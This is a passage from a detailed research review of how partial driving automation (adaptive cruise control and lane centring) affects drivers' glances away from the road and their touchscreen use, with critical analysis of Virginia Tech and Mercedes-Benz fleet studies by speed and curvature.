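Klauer, Han and colleagues divided the borrowers' experience by time spent with partial automation active: under 3 hours, 3 to 8 hours, and more than 8 hours. They tracked "high-risk" tasks, such as texting, that an earlier study had linked to crashes in older cars. As drivers gained experience, these tasks became more common with the systems on and less common with them off, and the two trends differed significantly (p = 0.005).

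Russell and colleagues had looked for change over time in the same recordings and found none. But they measured experience in weeks since the driver received the car, so a driver who rarely used automation could reach the fourth week with less practice than a daily user had after one. They also counted all secondary tasks together, so a total that included conversations with passengers could hide an increase in texting.

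The opposite trends suggest that drivers may have been saving risky tasks for when the car was steering. If so, automation could change when people text without changing how much they text over a whole trip. That would fit the Utah result that drivers did not text significantly more with automation than on automation-free days. The texting could still be dangerous, depending on whether lane centring and ACC make up for the driver's inattention. The trends could also reflect a change in the mix of drivers between stages, since only people who used automation a lot could reach the third stage.

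Measuring experience in hours also helps explain the differences between the Volvo groups. In the first two weeks, the nine drivers in group C each recorded about two hours of partial automation, compared with about 10 minutes per driver in group A and 14 minutes in group B. These totals omit driving at night and off motorways, but the gap is large. Group C may have passed through the cautious stage in a few days, whereas it lasted two weeks in the other groups. Reagan and colleagues similarly suggest that frequent use on roads where the system works well may have encouraged distraction earlier.

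Partial automation may change drivers' glances sooner than their secondary tasks. Antin and colleagues studied only the first three hours of use, because the older drivers never used the systems for longer, but drivers' average and longest glances away from the road were already longer with partial automation than without it. The older drivers looked away less often and for less time than the younger ones, and were less likely to do secondary tasks with the systems on. They also lived in a more rural area, so age may not fully explain these differences.

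### What counts as looking away

Researchers disagree about which glances count as looking away from the road, and automation may change some kinds of glances more than others. Russell and colleagues counted glances at mirrors and side windows as on-road but glances at the instrument panel as off-road. Antin and colleagues counted glances at the instrument cluster as on-road too. Drivers supervising automation have good reason to check the cluster because it shows whether the automated steering is on. In Russell and colleagues' samples without any secondary task, drivers made eight glances of more than two seconds at the cluster with both systems on, one with one system on and one with none. Antin and colleagues' definition would classify all of these glances as on-road.

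Anderson and colleagues showed how much the definition of "road" matters by applying two definitions to the same 30-second segments. The narrow one counts only the view ahead, and the broad one adds mirrors, windows and the instrument cluster.

| Average per segment | Narrow, automation off | Narrow, automation on | Broad, automation off | Broad, automation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time looking away | 4.58 s | 6.88 s | 2.05 s | 3.94 s |
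| Longest glance | 1.12 s | 1.79 s | 0.73 s | 1.39 s |
| Mean glance | 0.70 s | 0.90 s | 0.56 s | 0.88 s |
| Number of glances | 5.94 | 7.00 | 2.35 | 3.35 |

Under either definition, drivers looked away for about two seconds longer in each half-minute with automation on. This is a 50% increase under the narrow definition and a 92% increase under the broad one. The percentage is smaller under the narrow definition because it counts ordinary mirror checks as looking away, which adds to the total whether or not automation is on.

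The mean glance in this table probably includes zeros for segments in which the driver never looked away. If so, it mixes how long drivers looked away with whether they looked away at all. When Anderson and colleagues shortened the segments to 10 seconds and added some from motorways, the mean with automation on fell from 0.88 to 0.56 seconds under the broad definition. Shorter segments shouldn't shorten glances by a third, but more of them would contain no glance away. Antin and colleagues removed the zeros, so their study is better evidence that the glances themselves became longer. The number of glances did not change significantly in their data, and neither did total time looking away (p = 0.083).

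Russell and colleagues reported the percentage of time drivers spent looking away, not the length of each glance. During secondary tasks, drivers looked away 13.2 per cent of the time with both systems on and 11.7 per cent with neither on, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.11). Automation could lengthen glances without clearly changing this percentage if drivers also looked away less often or did easier tasks. The result is therefore compatible with the longer glances Antin and colleagues found, even though both studies used the same fleet of borrowed cars.

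### Speed, junctions and other traffic

Of the studies here, only Anderson and colleagues' study of Tesla owners reports testing whether the effect of automation depends on speed. They compared segments averaging below 37 mph with faster ones. Under the narrow definition, drivers' mean glances were 0.11 seconds longer in the slower segments, and their longest glances were about a third of a second longer. The effect of automation did not differ significantly between the two speed bands on any measure.

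General Motors, which helped with the study, chose 37 mph for its own reasons, but that speed is almost exactly the 60 km/h below which Naujoks and colleagues found more secondary tasks in congestion. If low speed itself were the cause, a similar pattern might appear on surface streets. Anderson and colleagues didn't find one there, which gives some support to the idea that queues mattered more than speed in the German experiment. But with only 12 drivers, they could easily have missed an interaction, and they counted glances rather than tasks. The average speed in the segments was also only 43 mph, so the result can't show what happens at motorway speeds.

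Junctions did change the effect of automation. The table shows how many more times drivers looked away in 30 seconds with automation on than with it off.

| Where the segment ended | Extra glances, narrow definition | Extra glances, broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, no junction | 1.34 | 0.72 |
| Driving straight through a junction | 2.90 | 2.48 |
| Turning at a junction | −1.07 | −0.23 |

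In manual driving, people looked away less often when they were about to drive straight through a junction than on an ordinary straight road. With automation on, they barely made this adjustment, even though they still had reason to be careful because lane centring and ACC don't monitor cross traffic. This difference between manual and automated driving is the clearest sign in the video studies that automation can weaken self-regulation in a particular place. As in the Utah interstate study, the statistical model did not account for differences in how individual drivers respond to automation, so with only 12 drivers the result probably looks more certain than it is.

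The turning segments are weak evidence of how drivers behave on bends. Autopilot at the time was not designed to turn at junctions, so drivers presumably had to steer, which could explain why automation made no significant difference in these segments. The researchers also classified each segment by its last six seconds, so most of a "turning" segment could be the approach to the turn.

By one measure, automation increased the time drivers spent looking away more on motorways than on surface streets. Under the broad definition, it added 0.95 seconds per 10-second segment on motorways and 0.30 seconds on surface streets. Motorways have higher speeds, gentler curves and no crossing traffic, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

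According to Anderson and colleagues, Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019) found that drivers using Level 2 systems adjust how much they look away to suit conditions such as a vehicle ahead. But a vehicle ahead made no difference to the results in Anderson and colleagues' own data.

The next table shows which interactions the main studies could test.

| Study | Automation and speed | Automation and curvature | Traffic, light and road type |
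|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan and colleagues | No, only above 25 mph | No | Motorways only, poorly lit video excluded |
| Russell and colleagues | No, only above 40 mph | No | Adjusted for traffic, weather and locality |
| Dunn and colleagues, owners | No, matched for speed | No | Matched for time of day |
| Dunn and colleagues, borrowers | No, only above 40 mph | No | Not matched |
| Klauer, Han and colleagues | No, analysed speed as an outcome | No | Examined time of day and road type |
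| Antin and colleagues | No, comparison driving above 40 mph | No | Examined time of day and road type |
| Anderson and colleagues | Yes, below and above 37 mph | No, only turns at junctions | Mostly surface streets, with and without a vehicle ahead |

None of these studies could test automation, speed and curvature together. Dunn and colleagues matched for speed, which keeps differences in speed from being mistaken for an effect of automation but doesn't show whether that effect is larger at 40 mph or at 70 mph. Reagan and colleagues excluded poorly lit video, which left out much night driving, including conditions like those of the San Antonio crash.

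Researchers could still add the missing curvature data, because Virginia Tech's borrowed cars logged GPS coordinates along with speed and lane position. They could use the coordinates to find the radius of the road for each of the roughly 3,400 samples that Russell and colleagues coded. Drivers in that fleet also had reason to be wary of bends, because the researchers who trained them had said the systems might not work as expected in some places, including on curvy roads.

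Newer recordings could provide a better test. The AAA Foundation and Virginia Tech project, *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), uses up to 18 months of recordings of each driver. The researchers plan to check whether drivers deliberately switch the systems on before a distracting task, which would help show whether drivers are saving such tasks for automated driving or doing more of them. They had posted no results by July 2026.

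## Glances at the touchscreen by speed and curvature in a test fleet

Ebel and colleagues analysed data from Mercedes-Benz test cars to fill a gap they had identified in research on how automation, speed and curvature interact. Their 2022 study used 10,139 episodes of touchscreen use from mid-October 2021 to mid-January 2022. Their 2023 study used 31,378 episodes from a full year, including those three months. No other published analyses of real driving appear to have examined all three factors together.

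### What the cars recorded

More than 100 cars of five models sent data over the mobile network. Mercedes-Benz employees drove them for tests, for transfers between sites and for leisure. A companion study, *On the Forces of Driver Distraction* (Ebel, Lingenfelder and Vogelsang, 2023), covers the same first three months and reports that most of those trips took place in Germany and that 90 per cent of the touchscreen use came from two large saloons, the S-Class and the EQS.

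The cars logged every touch on the central screen and recorded speed and steering wheel angle four times a second. A stereo camera behind the steering wheel tracked the driver's eyes and assigned each glance to an area such as the road or the touchscreen. It identified glances at the touchscreen correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. It stored no video, so the researchers could not check doubtful glances or see the surrounding traffic. They also had no data on weather, daylight or type of road.

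ACC and lane centring worked from standstill up to 210 km/h. The car could fully control its steering and speed in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h on multi-lane roads with separate carriageways, but the driver still had to watch the road.

### From touches to sequences

The drivers received no instructions, so the data contain no tasks with a known start and end. Ebel and colleagues instead grouped the touches into sequences, starting a new one whenever more than ten seconds had passed since the last touch. In *On the Forces of Driver Distraction*, they justify this threshold by noting that the resulting durations and total glance times match those in earlier research. However, if a driver stops using the screen for 12 seconds to steer round a bend and then resumes, the data will show two sequences, possibly both on straight road.

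They then removed sequences that could mislead them.

| Reason for removal | 2022 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences at the start | 30,158 | 98,038 |
| More than 41 touches | 342 | 899 |
| Car at a standstill | 1,424 | 3,228 |
| Passenger present | 16,249 | 47,724 |
| Automation switched on, off or to another level | 661 | 2,428 |
| Camera lost the eyes for more than 0.3 seconds | 1,342 | 5,118 |
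| No switch of gaze between screen and road | Not removed | 7,259 |
| Speed or steering errors | 1 | 4 |
| Sequences left | 10,139 | 31,378 |

Leaving out drives with a front-seat passenger excluded the most data, and was necessary because the cars could not detect who had touched the screen. The results therefore cover only drivers without a front-seat passenger.

For each remaining sequence, Ebel and colleagues calculated the mean duration of the driver's glances at the touchscreen and noted whether any lasted more than two seconds. They grouped the sequences by average speed into three bands: up to 50 km/h, 50 to 100 km/h, and above 100 km/h. A sequence counted as curved if the steering wheel turned more than 50 degrees at any moment or if its average angle exceeded 5 degrees. The speed and steering data ran from two seconds before the first touch to two seconds after the last.

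### Mean glances in six conditions

Sequences from one trip tend to resemble each other, since the driver and the weather are usually the same throughout. Ebel and colleagues therefore used mixed-effects models, a form of regression that gives each trip its own baseline and, in the 2023 study, each type of car as well:

log(mean glance) = constant + automation + speed + curve + interactions + trip + car + error

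The constant in the 2023 model, 7.25, represents manual driving on a straight road at up to 50 km/h, and e^7.25 gives a typical glance of about 1,410 milliseconds. Partial automation adds 0.39 at the same speed and on the same kind of road, which makes glances about 48 per cent longer (e^0.39 is 1.48). Ebel and colleagues, who used unrounded coefficients, report 47 per cent.

The estimates for the other conditions also include interaction terms. For a curve at 50 to 100 km/h, the estimate is the sum of the same 0.39, −0.04 for automation in that speed band, −0.15 for automation on a curve, and 0.07 for the combination of automation, speed band and curve. The total is 0.27, which corresponds to an increase of about 30 per cent. The percentages in this table are as published, and the durations are calculated from the coefficients.

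| Road | Speed | Manual | Partial automation | Increase in seconds | Increase in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Up to 50 km/h | 1.41 s | 2.08 s | 0.67 s | 47% |
| Straight | 50–100 km/h | 1.26 s | 1.79 s | 0.53 s | 42% |
| Straight | Over 100 km/h | 1.19 s | 1.62 s | 0.43 s | 36% |
| Curved | Up to 50 km/h | 1.29 s | 1.64 s | 0.35 s | 27% |
| Curved | 50–100 km/h | 1.12 s | 1.47 s | 0.35 s | 30% |
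| Curved | Over 100 km/h | 1.10 s | 1.42 s | 0.32 s | 29% |

Automation lengthened glances significantly in all six conditions. The increase was smaller on curves than on straights in every speed band, both in seconds and in per cent. It shrank as speed rose on straights but hardly changed with speed on curves.

Drivers using automation looked away for less time on faster roads, but not by enough to offset the higher speed. On straights, cars covered about 6 metres during the extra glance time at 30 km/h, 11 metres at 75 km/h and 14 metres at 120 km/h.

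The difference between curves and straights is clear at low speed, where the interaction is −0.15 with a standard error of 0.04. It is less certain above 100 km/h, where the two relevant terms add up to −0.05. A rough 95 per cent interval for that sum, calculated from the published standard errors and treating the speed bands as independent, is about −0.14 to 0.04. On fast roads, the increase on curves could therefore be somewhat smaller than on straights or about the same.

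ACC alone lengthened mean glances significantly only on straights above 50 km/h, by 15 per cent in the middle speed band and 19 per cent in the top one. On curves, the coefficients imply increases of 5 per cent or less. The steering-relief explanation predicts that adding lane centring to ACC should have a larger effect where there is more steering to do. Above 100 km/h, adding it lengthened glances by about 14 per cent on straights and 25 per cent on curves. This difference is in the predicted direction, but its uncertainty is about as large as the difference itself, because only 1,542 of the 31,378 sequences involved ACC alone. The explanation also predicts that ACC alone should have about the same effect on straights and curves, but in these estimates it did not.

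### Long glances on fast curves

The second outcome was whether a sequence contained at least one long glance. The model for this outcome estimates the logarithm of the odds, so the terms are added in the same way but the results are odds ratios. On a curve above 100 km/h, the terms for partial automation are 1.29, 0.17, −0.54 and 0.87. They add up to 1.79, which gives an odds ratio of e^1.79, or 6.0.

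| Road | Speed | Chance of a long glance, manual | Chance of a long glance, partial automation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Up to 50 km/h | 55% | 82% | 3.6 |
| Straight | 50–100 km/h | 43% | 76% | 4.2 |
| Straight | Over 100 km/h | 39% | 73% | 4.3 |
| Curved | Up to 50 km/h | 42% | 60% | 2.1 |
| Curved | 50–100 km/h | 30% | 53% | 2.6 |
| Curved | Over 100 km/h | 21% | 61% | 6.0 |

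The chances again come from the coefficients, for a trip and a car with average baselines. They look high because each is the chance of at least one long glance in a whole sequence, and the median sequence in the 2023 data had five glances.

Below 100 km/h, automation affected both the mean glance length and the odds of a long glance less on curves than on straights. Above 100 km/h, it lengthened the mean glance by a smaller percentage on curves than on straights (29% against 36%), but raised the odds of a long glance by more (6.0 times against 4.3).

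Both can be true, since a few long glances barely change a mean. Automation might mostly add an occasional long glance on fast curves. The Toronto simulator study found a similar pattern in novices but not in experienced drivers, and the fleet's drivers were experts.

The table also shows why the odds ratio is large. Manual drivers were half as likely to take a long glance on fast curves as on slow ones, while drivers using automation were about equally likely to take one on either. Manual drivers seem to have kept their glances short because the curves were fast, and drivers using automation seem to have done so less.

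A ratio of 6.0 makes the statistics look more decisive than they are. The three-way term of 0.87 is significant (standard error 0.30), but it reflects a difference between speed bands. On slow roads automation mattered less on curves than on straights, and on fast roads this was no longer so. That doesn't establish that automation mattered *more* on fast curves. On fast roads, the same rough method as before puts the odds ratio on curves at 1.4 times the one on straights, with an interval from about 0.9 to 2.2.

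Longer sequences probably explain a little of the automation effect. With partial automation, drivers touched the screen 17 per cent more often per sequence, and more glances mean more opportunities for a long one. If each glance had a one-in-ten chance of being long, the chance of at least one long glance would be 41 per cent with five glances and 47 per cent with six. That is an odds ratio of about 1.3, far below the ratios in the table.

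### Why 263 per cent is too high

Both studies also fitted a simpler model of long glances, with automation as the only factor. The coefficient for partial automation was 1.29 in both, an odds ratio of 3.6. Ebel and colleagues reported this 263 per cent increase in the odds of a long glance as an increase in its probability.

In the 2023 model, the odds that a sequence contained a long glance were 263 per cent higher with partial automation than with manual driving. On a typical trip, the probability rose from 44 to 74 per cent, an increase of 30 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds. The probability itself can't have risen by 263 per cent, because that would take it to 159 per cent. In the 2022 model, it rose from 28 to 59 per cent, slightly more than doubling.

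The difference is this large because long glances, unlike crashes, were common. Ebel and colleagues' 263 per cent and the 425 per cent from a Tesla study by Morando and colleagues measure different things, because the Tesla figure describes the share of individual glances that were long. Ebel and colleagues suggested that differences in roads, systems or recording methods explained the gap, but the difference in measures is enough to explain it.

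### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The 2023 study partly repeats the first with more data, so readers can see which results still held. The 2022 figures for curves and all the odds ratios follow from the published coefficients.

| Road | Speed | Longer mean glance, 2022 | Longer mean glance, 2023 | Odds ratio for a long glance, 2022 | Odds ratio for a long glance, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
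| Straight | Up to 50 km/h | 17% | 47% | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Straight | 50–100 km/h | 26% | 42% | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Straight | Over 100 km/h | 17% | 36% | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Curved | Up to 50 km/h | 26% | 27% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Curved | 50–100 km/h | 28% | 30% | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Curved | Over 100 km/h | 44% | 29% | 18.0 | 6.0 |

In every speed band, automation appeared to lengthen mean glances more on curves than on straights in the 2022 study, but less in the 2023 study. The 2022 result was uncertain. Its interaction term for slow curves was 0.07 with a standard error of 0.10, which is compatible with no difference and nearly compatible with the later study's −0.15. Some of its conditions contained only 30 to 50 sequences, and Ebel and colleagues warned against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. The same caution applies to their finding that mean glances on fast curves were 47 per cent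 longer with partial automation than with ACC alone, which was part of the basis for their suggestion that drivers trust lane centring on bends. In the later data, that difference fell to about 25 per cent.

The three-way interaction term for long glances kept its sign and stayed significant, but fell from 2.25 to 0.87. Estimates from small samples often shrink like this, because effects in such samples reach significance mainly when chance has exaggerated them. An odds ratio of 18, or a rise from 9 to 65 per cent, was never a very plausible size for this effect.

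The largest change is in the first row, where the difference between 17 and 47 per cent is about five times its standard error, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Between the two studies, Ebel and colleagues started to remove sequences with no look at the road, Mercedes-Benz kept updating the cars' software, and drivers used partial automation far more. It was active in 714 of the 10,139 sequences in 2022 (7 per cent) and in 11,378 of the 31,378 in 2023 (36 per cent). This increase suggests that the cars were making different kinds of trips, perhaps with more motorway traffic jams, or that later software made people more willing to use the systems. The effect on slow straights differed more between the two studies than the effects on slow straights and slow curves differed within the later one.

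The studies share some months of data, so they are less independent than they appear. This matters mainly for manual driving, where the 2022 data had 8,655 sequences, nearly half the later total of 18,449. Most of the partial automation data in the later study must be new.

### What counted as a curve

The steering wheel angle is a poor substitute for a map, because the same angle means different bends at different speeds.

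*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) uses a simple "bicycle" model of a car, which merges each pair of wheels into one. In such a model, the radius of a turn at low speed is roughly the wheelbase divided by the angle of the front wheels in radians. With an assumed steering ratio of 15, turning the steering wheel by 5 degrees turns the front wheels by a third of a degree, or 0.0058 radians. An assumed wheelbase of 2.9 m then gives a radius of about 500 m. The S-Class and EQS have longer wheelbases, and 3.2 m would give 550 m.

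This geometry ignores tyre slip, as Jokinen and colleagues acknowledge. In a corner, tyres point slightly away from the direction in which they travel. Manufacturers usually design cars so that the front tyres slip more than the rear ones, and the driver then has to turn the wheel further to follow the same bend at higher speed. A standard way to allow for this is to add a term that grows with lateral acceleration:

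front wheel angle = L/R + K × v²/R

Here L is the wheelbase, R the radius, v the speed and K a property of the car. The table uses an assumed K of 2 degrees per g of lateral acceleration, a plausible value for a road car, and shows the bend that corresponds to 5 degrees at the steering wheel.

| Speed | Radius | Lateral acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 540 m | 0.1 m/s² |
| 75 km/h | 760 m | 0.6 m/s² |
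| 120 km/h | 1,180 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The bends classed as "curved" are gentler in the top speed band than in the bottom one, but they require several times as much sideways force. Comparing curves across speed bands therefore means comparing different bends as well as different speeds.

The other criterion, 50 degrees at any moment, widens the gap between slow and fast sequences. At 30 km/h, that angle corresponds to a radius of about 54 m, and any turn at a junction would exceed 50 degrees. At 120 km/h, the same angle would take the car close to the limit of tyre grip, so hardly any fast sequence can have qualified this way. Slow "curved" sequences must therefore include many street corners and roundabouts, while fast ones are long, steady bends.

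Fast curves also have to be long relative to the sequence, because a sequence counts as curved only if its average angle exceeds 5 degrees. At 120 km/h, a ten-second sequence with two-second margins at each end covers about 470 metres. If half of that was straight, the whole sequence would probably count as straight. Short sequences count as curved more easily, and they contain fewer glances, which may partly explain why long glances seemed so rare in manual driving on fast curves. If Ebel and colleagues averaged left and right angles with opposite signs, as the phrase "absolute mean" suggests, the angles in an S-bend could cancel out.

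At low speeds, the contrast between 47 and 27 per cent is hard to interpret because, as Ebel and colleagues acknowledge, the data for straight roads mix motorway queues with city streets. The bias described earlier could therefore make automation's effect on slow straights look larger than it is, which may largely explain why the effect appears weaker on slow curves.

### The drivers and the missing sequences

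The drivers were employees who knew the cars and held a special licence for driving prototypes. Ebel and colleagues expect that most were middle-aged. They note that experienced drivers may divide their attention more sensibly, or may do more secondary tasks with automation, as in Naujoks and colleagues' experiment. Some of the drivers were testing functions of the car as part of their work, but Ebel and colleagues saw no sign in the data that anyone deliberately tested the touchscreen while driving.

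Privacy rules prevented the researchers from identifying drivers, so they could tell trips apart but not whether ten trips came from ten people or one. If people who like to look at screens also use automation more, their habits will appear in the results as an effect of automation. The trip baselines reduce this problem only partly, since the 2023 data contain an average of three sequences per trip, and many trips can't have included both manual and automated sequences. Comparing the unadjusted and adjusted figures gives some indication of how much such differences matter. The median of the mean glance was 1.24 seconds in manual driving and 1.83 with partial automation, an increase of 48 per cent, but the estimated increase was 36 per cent after adjusting for trip and type of car.

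Ebel and colleagues wanted to study how drivers divide their attention, so in 2023 they kept only sequences in which drivers switched their gaze between the screen and the road. This removed almost a fifth of the sequences that remained at that stage. Many of these must have been a single tap with a single glance, which *On the Forces of Driver Distraction* had kept because such brief use is part of everyday driving. The rule also removed any sequence in which the driver stared at the screen throughout, which is the most dangerous behaviour in the data.

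Selecting sequences by drivers' glances, when glances are also the outcome, can distort the comparison unpredictably. If manual drivers took more quick single glances, removing them would lengthen the manual average and make automation seem less distracting. If automation encouraged drivers to finish a task in one long glance, removing those sequences would also hide some of its effect. But if the single glances removed from automated driving were mostly short, the effect would seem too large. Analysing the 2023 data with and without these sequences would show whether, and in which direction, removing them changes the result.

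Ebel and colleagues also excluded every sequence in which the level of automation changed, so their results omit any case in which a driver took back the steering on a bend with one hand still on the screen.

### Whether automation matters more than speed or curvature

Both studies conclude that automation affects drivers' behaviour more than speed or curvature does. The 2023 glance data support this when each factor is considered separately. Partial automation lengthened mean glances by 36 per cent. Compared with slower driving, glances were 6 per cent shorter at 50 to 100 km/h and 8 per cent shorter above 100 km/h. Curves shortened them by about 13 per cent. A model with only automation also fitted the data considerably better than one with only speed or only curvature.

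In manual driving, the typical glance was 28 per cent longer on a slow straight than on a fast curve, about the same as the 29 per cent that automation added on fast curves. The odds of a long glance were 4.8 times as high on a slow straight as on a fast curve, a larger ratio than the 3.6 for partial automation overall.

The ranking also depends on how finely the researchers measured each factor. They compared automation fully on with fully off, but grouped speed into three broad bands and used a curvature cut-off that counts gentle bends as curves. A study limited to sharp bends might rank curvature much higher, because only the sharper curve in Tsimhoni and Green's simulator slowed map reading noticeably. Together, the three factors account for only 9 per cent of the variation in mean glances (on the logarithmic scale), while trip and type of car account for another 35 per cent.

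Based on the size of the automation effect, Ebel and colleagues argue that the fixed limits in US guidelines on how long drivers may look at a screen during a task should instead vary with automation and driving demand. They state that this assumes drivers kept their driving about equally safe in all conditions. This assumption can't be tested with their data, which contain no crashes or hazards. Drivers' glances would look the same whether they judged correctly how much attention the system saved them or trusted it too much.

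### Related models and later data

In *On the Forces of Driver Distraction*, Ebel and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the first three months of data. It used the touches, speed, steering angle and automation to predict whether a sequence contained a long glance, and was right 68 per cent of the time on a set where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. A second forest predicted the total time spent looking at the screen with an average error of 2.4 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for always guessing the median.

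The study used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure how each input affected the forest's predictions. For each sequence, the method divides the difference between the forest's prediction and its average prediction among the inputs, according to how much each one changes the prediction when added to different combinations of the others. ACC raised the predicted chance of a long glance, more so at higher speeds. This matches the 2023 mixed-effects model, in which ACC alone lengthened glances on straights only above 50 km/h.

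Speeds below 50 km/h raised the predicted chance of a long glance, and speeds above 125 km/h lowered it. Between 50 and 125 km/h, speed made almost no difference. If that is right, the "over 100 km/h" band in the other studies mixes drivers who had not yet adjusted their glances with drivers who had. *On the Forces of Driver Distraction* also plots the steering angle but draws no conclusion about curves.

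Shapley values describe how the forest makes its predictions, and Ebel and colleagues caution that they don't show causes. They also don't reliably separate the effects of inputs that usually occur together, as ACC and lane centring do. This may be why the forest did not reproduce Carsten and colleagues' finding that automating the steering changes behaviour more than automating the speed. The 2023 mixed-effects models are more consistent with that finding, as mean glances increased by 11 per cent with ACC alone and by 36 per cent with both ACC and lane centring. However, the fleet data contain no condition with lane centring alone.

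The only follow-up appears to be by Jokinen and colleagues, who built a simulated driver and compared it with recordings from the same fleet. One part of the simulation learns to drive, another learns to search a screen, and a supervisor selects which of the two controls the eyes. While the simulated driver looks at the screen, it has to estimate the car's position, and the estimate becomes less certain with every tenth of a second. The simulated driver loses points if the car leaves the road, so the expected loss grows with the uncertainty until looking up gives a better expected score. The expected loss grows faster at high speed, which shortens glances, and more slowly when lane centring holds the car in position, which lengthens them.

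Jokinen and colleagues tuned the simulation to a laboratory experiment at 60 and 120 km/h. They then compared it, without further adjustment, with 27,676 sequences the fleet recorded on 7,511 trips between February 2022 and February 2023. In both the simulation and the fleet data, glances at the touchscreen became shorter as speed rose and were longer when lane centring was on. The published fit is close (R² = 0.97), but it rests on only six averages, for three speed bands with lane centring on and off.

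This confirms the main effects of speed and automation more than it tests anything new. About two-thirds of the recording period overlaps with the 2023 study, and the cars belong to the same company. The simulation predicts shorter glances on curves, with the effect depending on speed and automation, but Jokinen and colleagues did not check this against the fleet data, although the cars had recorded steering angle.

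The simulation contains no other traffic, so its driver only has to keep to the lane and the speed limit. Its glances were still longer with lane centring, which shows that steering relief could cause the effect, but not that it does. Lane centring affected the simulated driver more than it affected real drivers. Its glances were slightly longer than theirs with lane centring and slightly shorter without it. Jokinen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the traffic and pedestrians that real drivers have to deal with.

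Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way analysis with another manufacturer's cars, and outsiders can't reanalyse the original recordings because Ebel and colleagues don't have permission to share them. A Mercedes-Benz subsidiary funded the 2023 study and employed one of its authors. The company could answer the question about curves much better with the kind of data its cars already collect, if it matched the cars' positions to a map and used the road's actual radius instead of the steering-angle test.

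## How much and on what drivers touch the screen

The Mercedes-Benz test cars also logged which parts of the touchscreen drivers used and how they touched them. Ebel and colleagues used these logs in 2023 to study tactical self-regulation. With partial automation on, drivers touched the screen more times per spell of use, and more of those spells included maps and lists. But the data begin only when a driver touches the screen, so they can't show how often drivers decide to use it.

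### Touches and gestures

Ebel and colleagues counted the touches in each sequence, a run of touches with no gap longer than ten seconds. According to their model, a typical sequence in slow manual driving on a straight road had 5.7 touches. The table shows how the count changes with each factor, with the others held constant. The speed columns are relative to driving at up to 50 km/h.

| Type of touch | ACC alone | Partial automation | Curve | 50–100 km/h | Over 100 km/h |
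|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All touches | +12% | +17% | −16% | +4% | +1% |
| Taps | +7% | +7% | −12% | +3% | −1% |
| Drags | +34% | +73% | −34% | +13% | +16% |
| Multi-finger gestures | +32% | +60% | −28% | +3% | +4% |

Speed had little effect, except that drivers dragged on the screen more above 50 km/h. The two figures for multi-finger gestures at higher speeds are not statistically significant, and neither are the changes in taps and in all touches combined above 100 km/h.

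The average sequence in the whole dataset had 5.0 taps, 0.8 drags and 0.7 multi-finger gestures. Applying the percentages for partial automation to these averages suggests that drags and multi-finger gestures made up about three-quarters of the extra touches.

The number of touches per sequence can also change even if drivers use the screen as much as before. Suppose a driver enters an address with 12 touches but stops halfway to watch the road for 11 seconds. Under the ten-second rule, this counts as two sequences of six touches. If lane centring leads the driver to pause for only eight seconds, the same 12 touches count as one sequence, and the average doubles. Some of the 17 per cent increase could therefore come from shorter pauses, which would be operational self-regulation.

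Longer pauses on bends could likewise explain part of the decrease on curves. Short sequences are also more easily classified as curved on fast roads, which would lower the count there even if drivers did not change their behaviour on bends.

### Maps, lists and the bottom bar

Ebel and colleagues also estimated the odds that a sequence included each type of screen element. The chances below are calculated from their coefficients for slow driving on a straight road, assuming a trip and a car with average baselines.

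| Element | Chance, manual | Chance, partial automation | Odds ratio, partial automation | Odds ratio, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 8% | 13% | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| List | 27% | 33% | 1.28 | 0.88 |
| Button | 37% | 41% | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| Fixed bottom bar | 49% | 45% | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Curves do not significantly affect drivers' use of buttons or the bottom bar. The bar holds music and climate controls and stays in the same place on every screen, so drivers can find it quickly, while maps and lists take more looking. Ebel and colleagues conclude that driving demand affects complex actions more than simple ones, and that drivers save complex actions for straight roads or for when the automation is on. They suggest that drivers use the bar less with automation because they have enough spare attention to open the media app and choose from all the songs, instead of pressing "skip" on the bar.

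The gesture and map results both support this reading, but they are not independent. People drag a map to move it and usually zoom with two fingers, so more map use would increase both gestures. Some map use also helps with the journey, such as checking for a traffic jam ahead.

Other elements fit less well. Typing on the on-screen keyboard is surely demanding, but its odds ratio with partial automation was 1.23 (95 per cent interval about 0.94 to 1.62), which is consistent with no change. Drivers typed in fewer than a tenth of sequences, so there may have been too little data to detect a real increase. The odds of using Apple CarPlay or Android Auto, which show a phone's apps on the car's screen, were 27 per cent lower with partial automation, even though these apps also include maps and lists.

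The speed results also complicate the argument that drivers do fewer complex things when driving is more demanding. Above 100 km/h, the odds of typing were 27 per cent lower than at speeds up to 50 km/h, but the odds of using a map were 14 per cent higher and those of using a list 9 per cent higher. Fast roads are often motorways, with no junctions or pedestrians, so they may demand less of the driver than slower streets.

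### Effects of ACC that disappeared

In the 2022 study, Ebel and colleagues found that ACC alone significantly raised the odds of using each of the six common types of element, with odds ratios from 1.4 for buttons to 2.2 for maps. In the 2023 study, the odds ratios for ACC alone ranged from 0.99 to 1.20, and none was significant. The effects of partial automation on tabs and app icons also disappeared in 2023, while those on maps and lists became smaller but remained significant.

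Ebel and colleagues suggest that updates to the screen's software may explain why the ACC effects disappeared. This is possible, but the two studies share their first three months of data. The 2022 study had 770 sequences with ACC alone and the 2023 study had 1,542, so up to half of the 2023 sequences could also be in the 2022 study. If the shared sequences still showed the original effect, ACC would need to have roughly the opposite effect in the remaining months for the overall result to be close to zero.

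The 2023 filter, which removed sequences with no switch of gaze between screen and road, may be a better explanation. Many of those sequences were probably single taps, which involve only one element. If single taps were more common in manual driving, they would have made every element seem more used with ACC in 2022, and removing them would have shrunk the differences. Five of the six elements appeared in a larger share of manual sequences in 2023, as expected if the filter removed many single taps. Running the 2023 models on the first three months alone, with and without the new filter, would show whether this explanation is right.

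### No sign of an interaction

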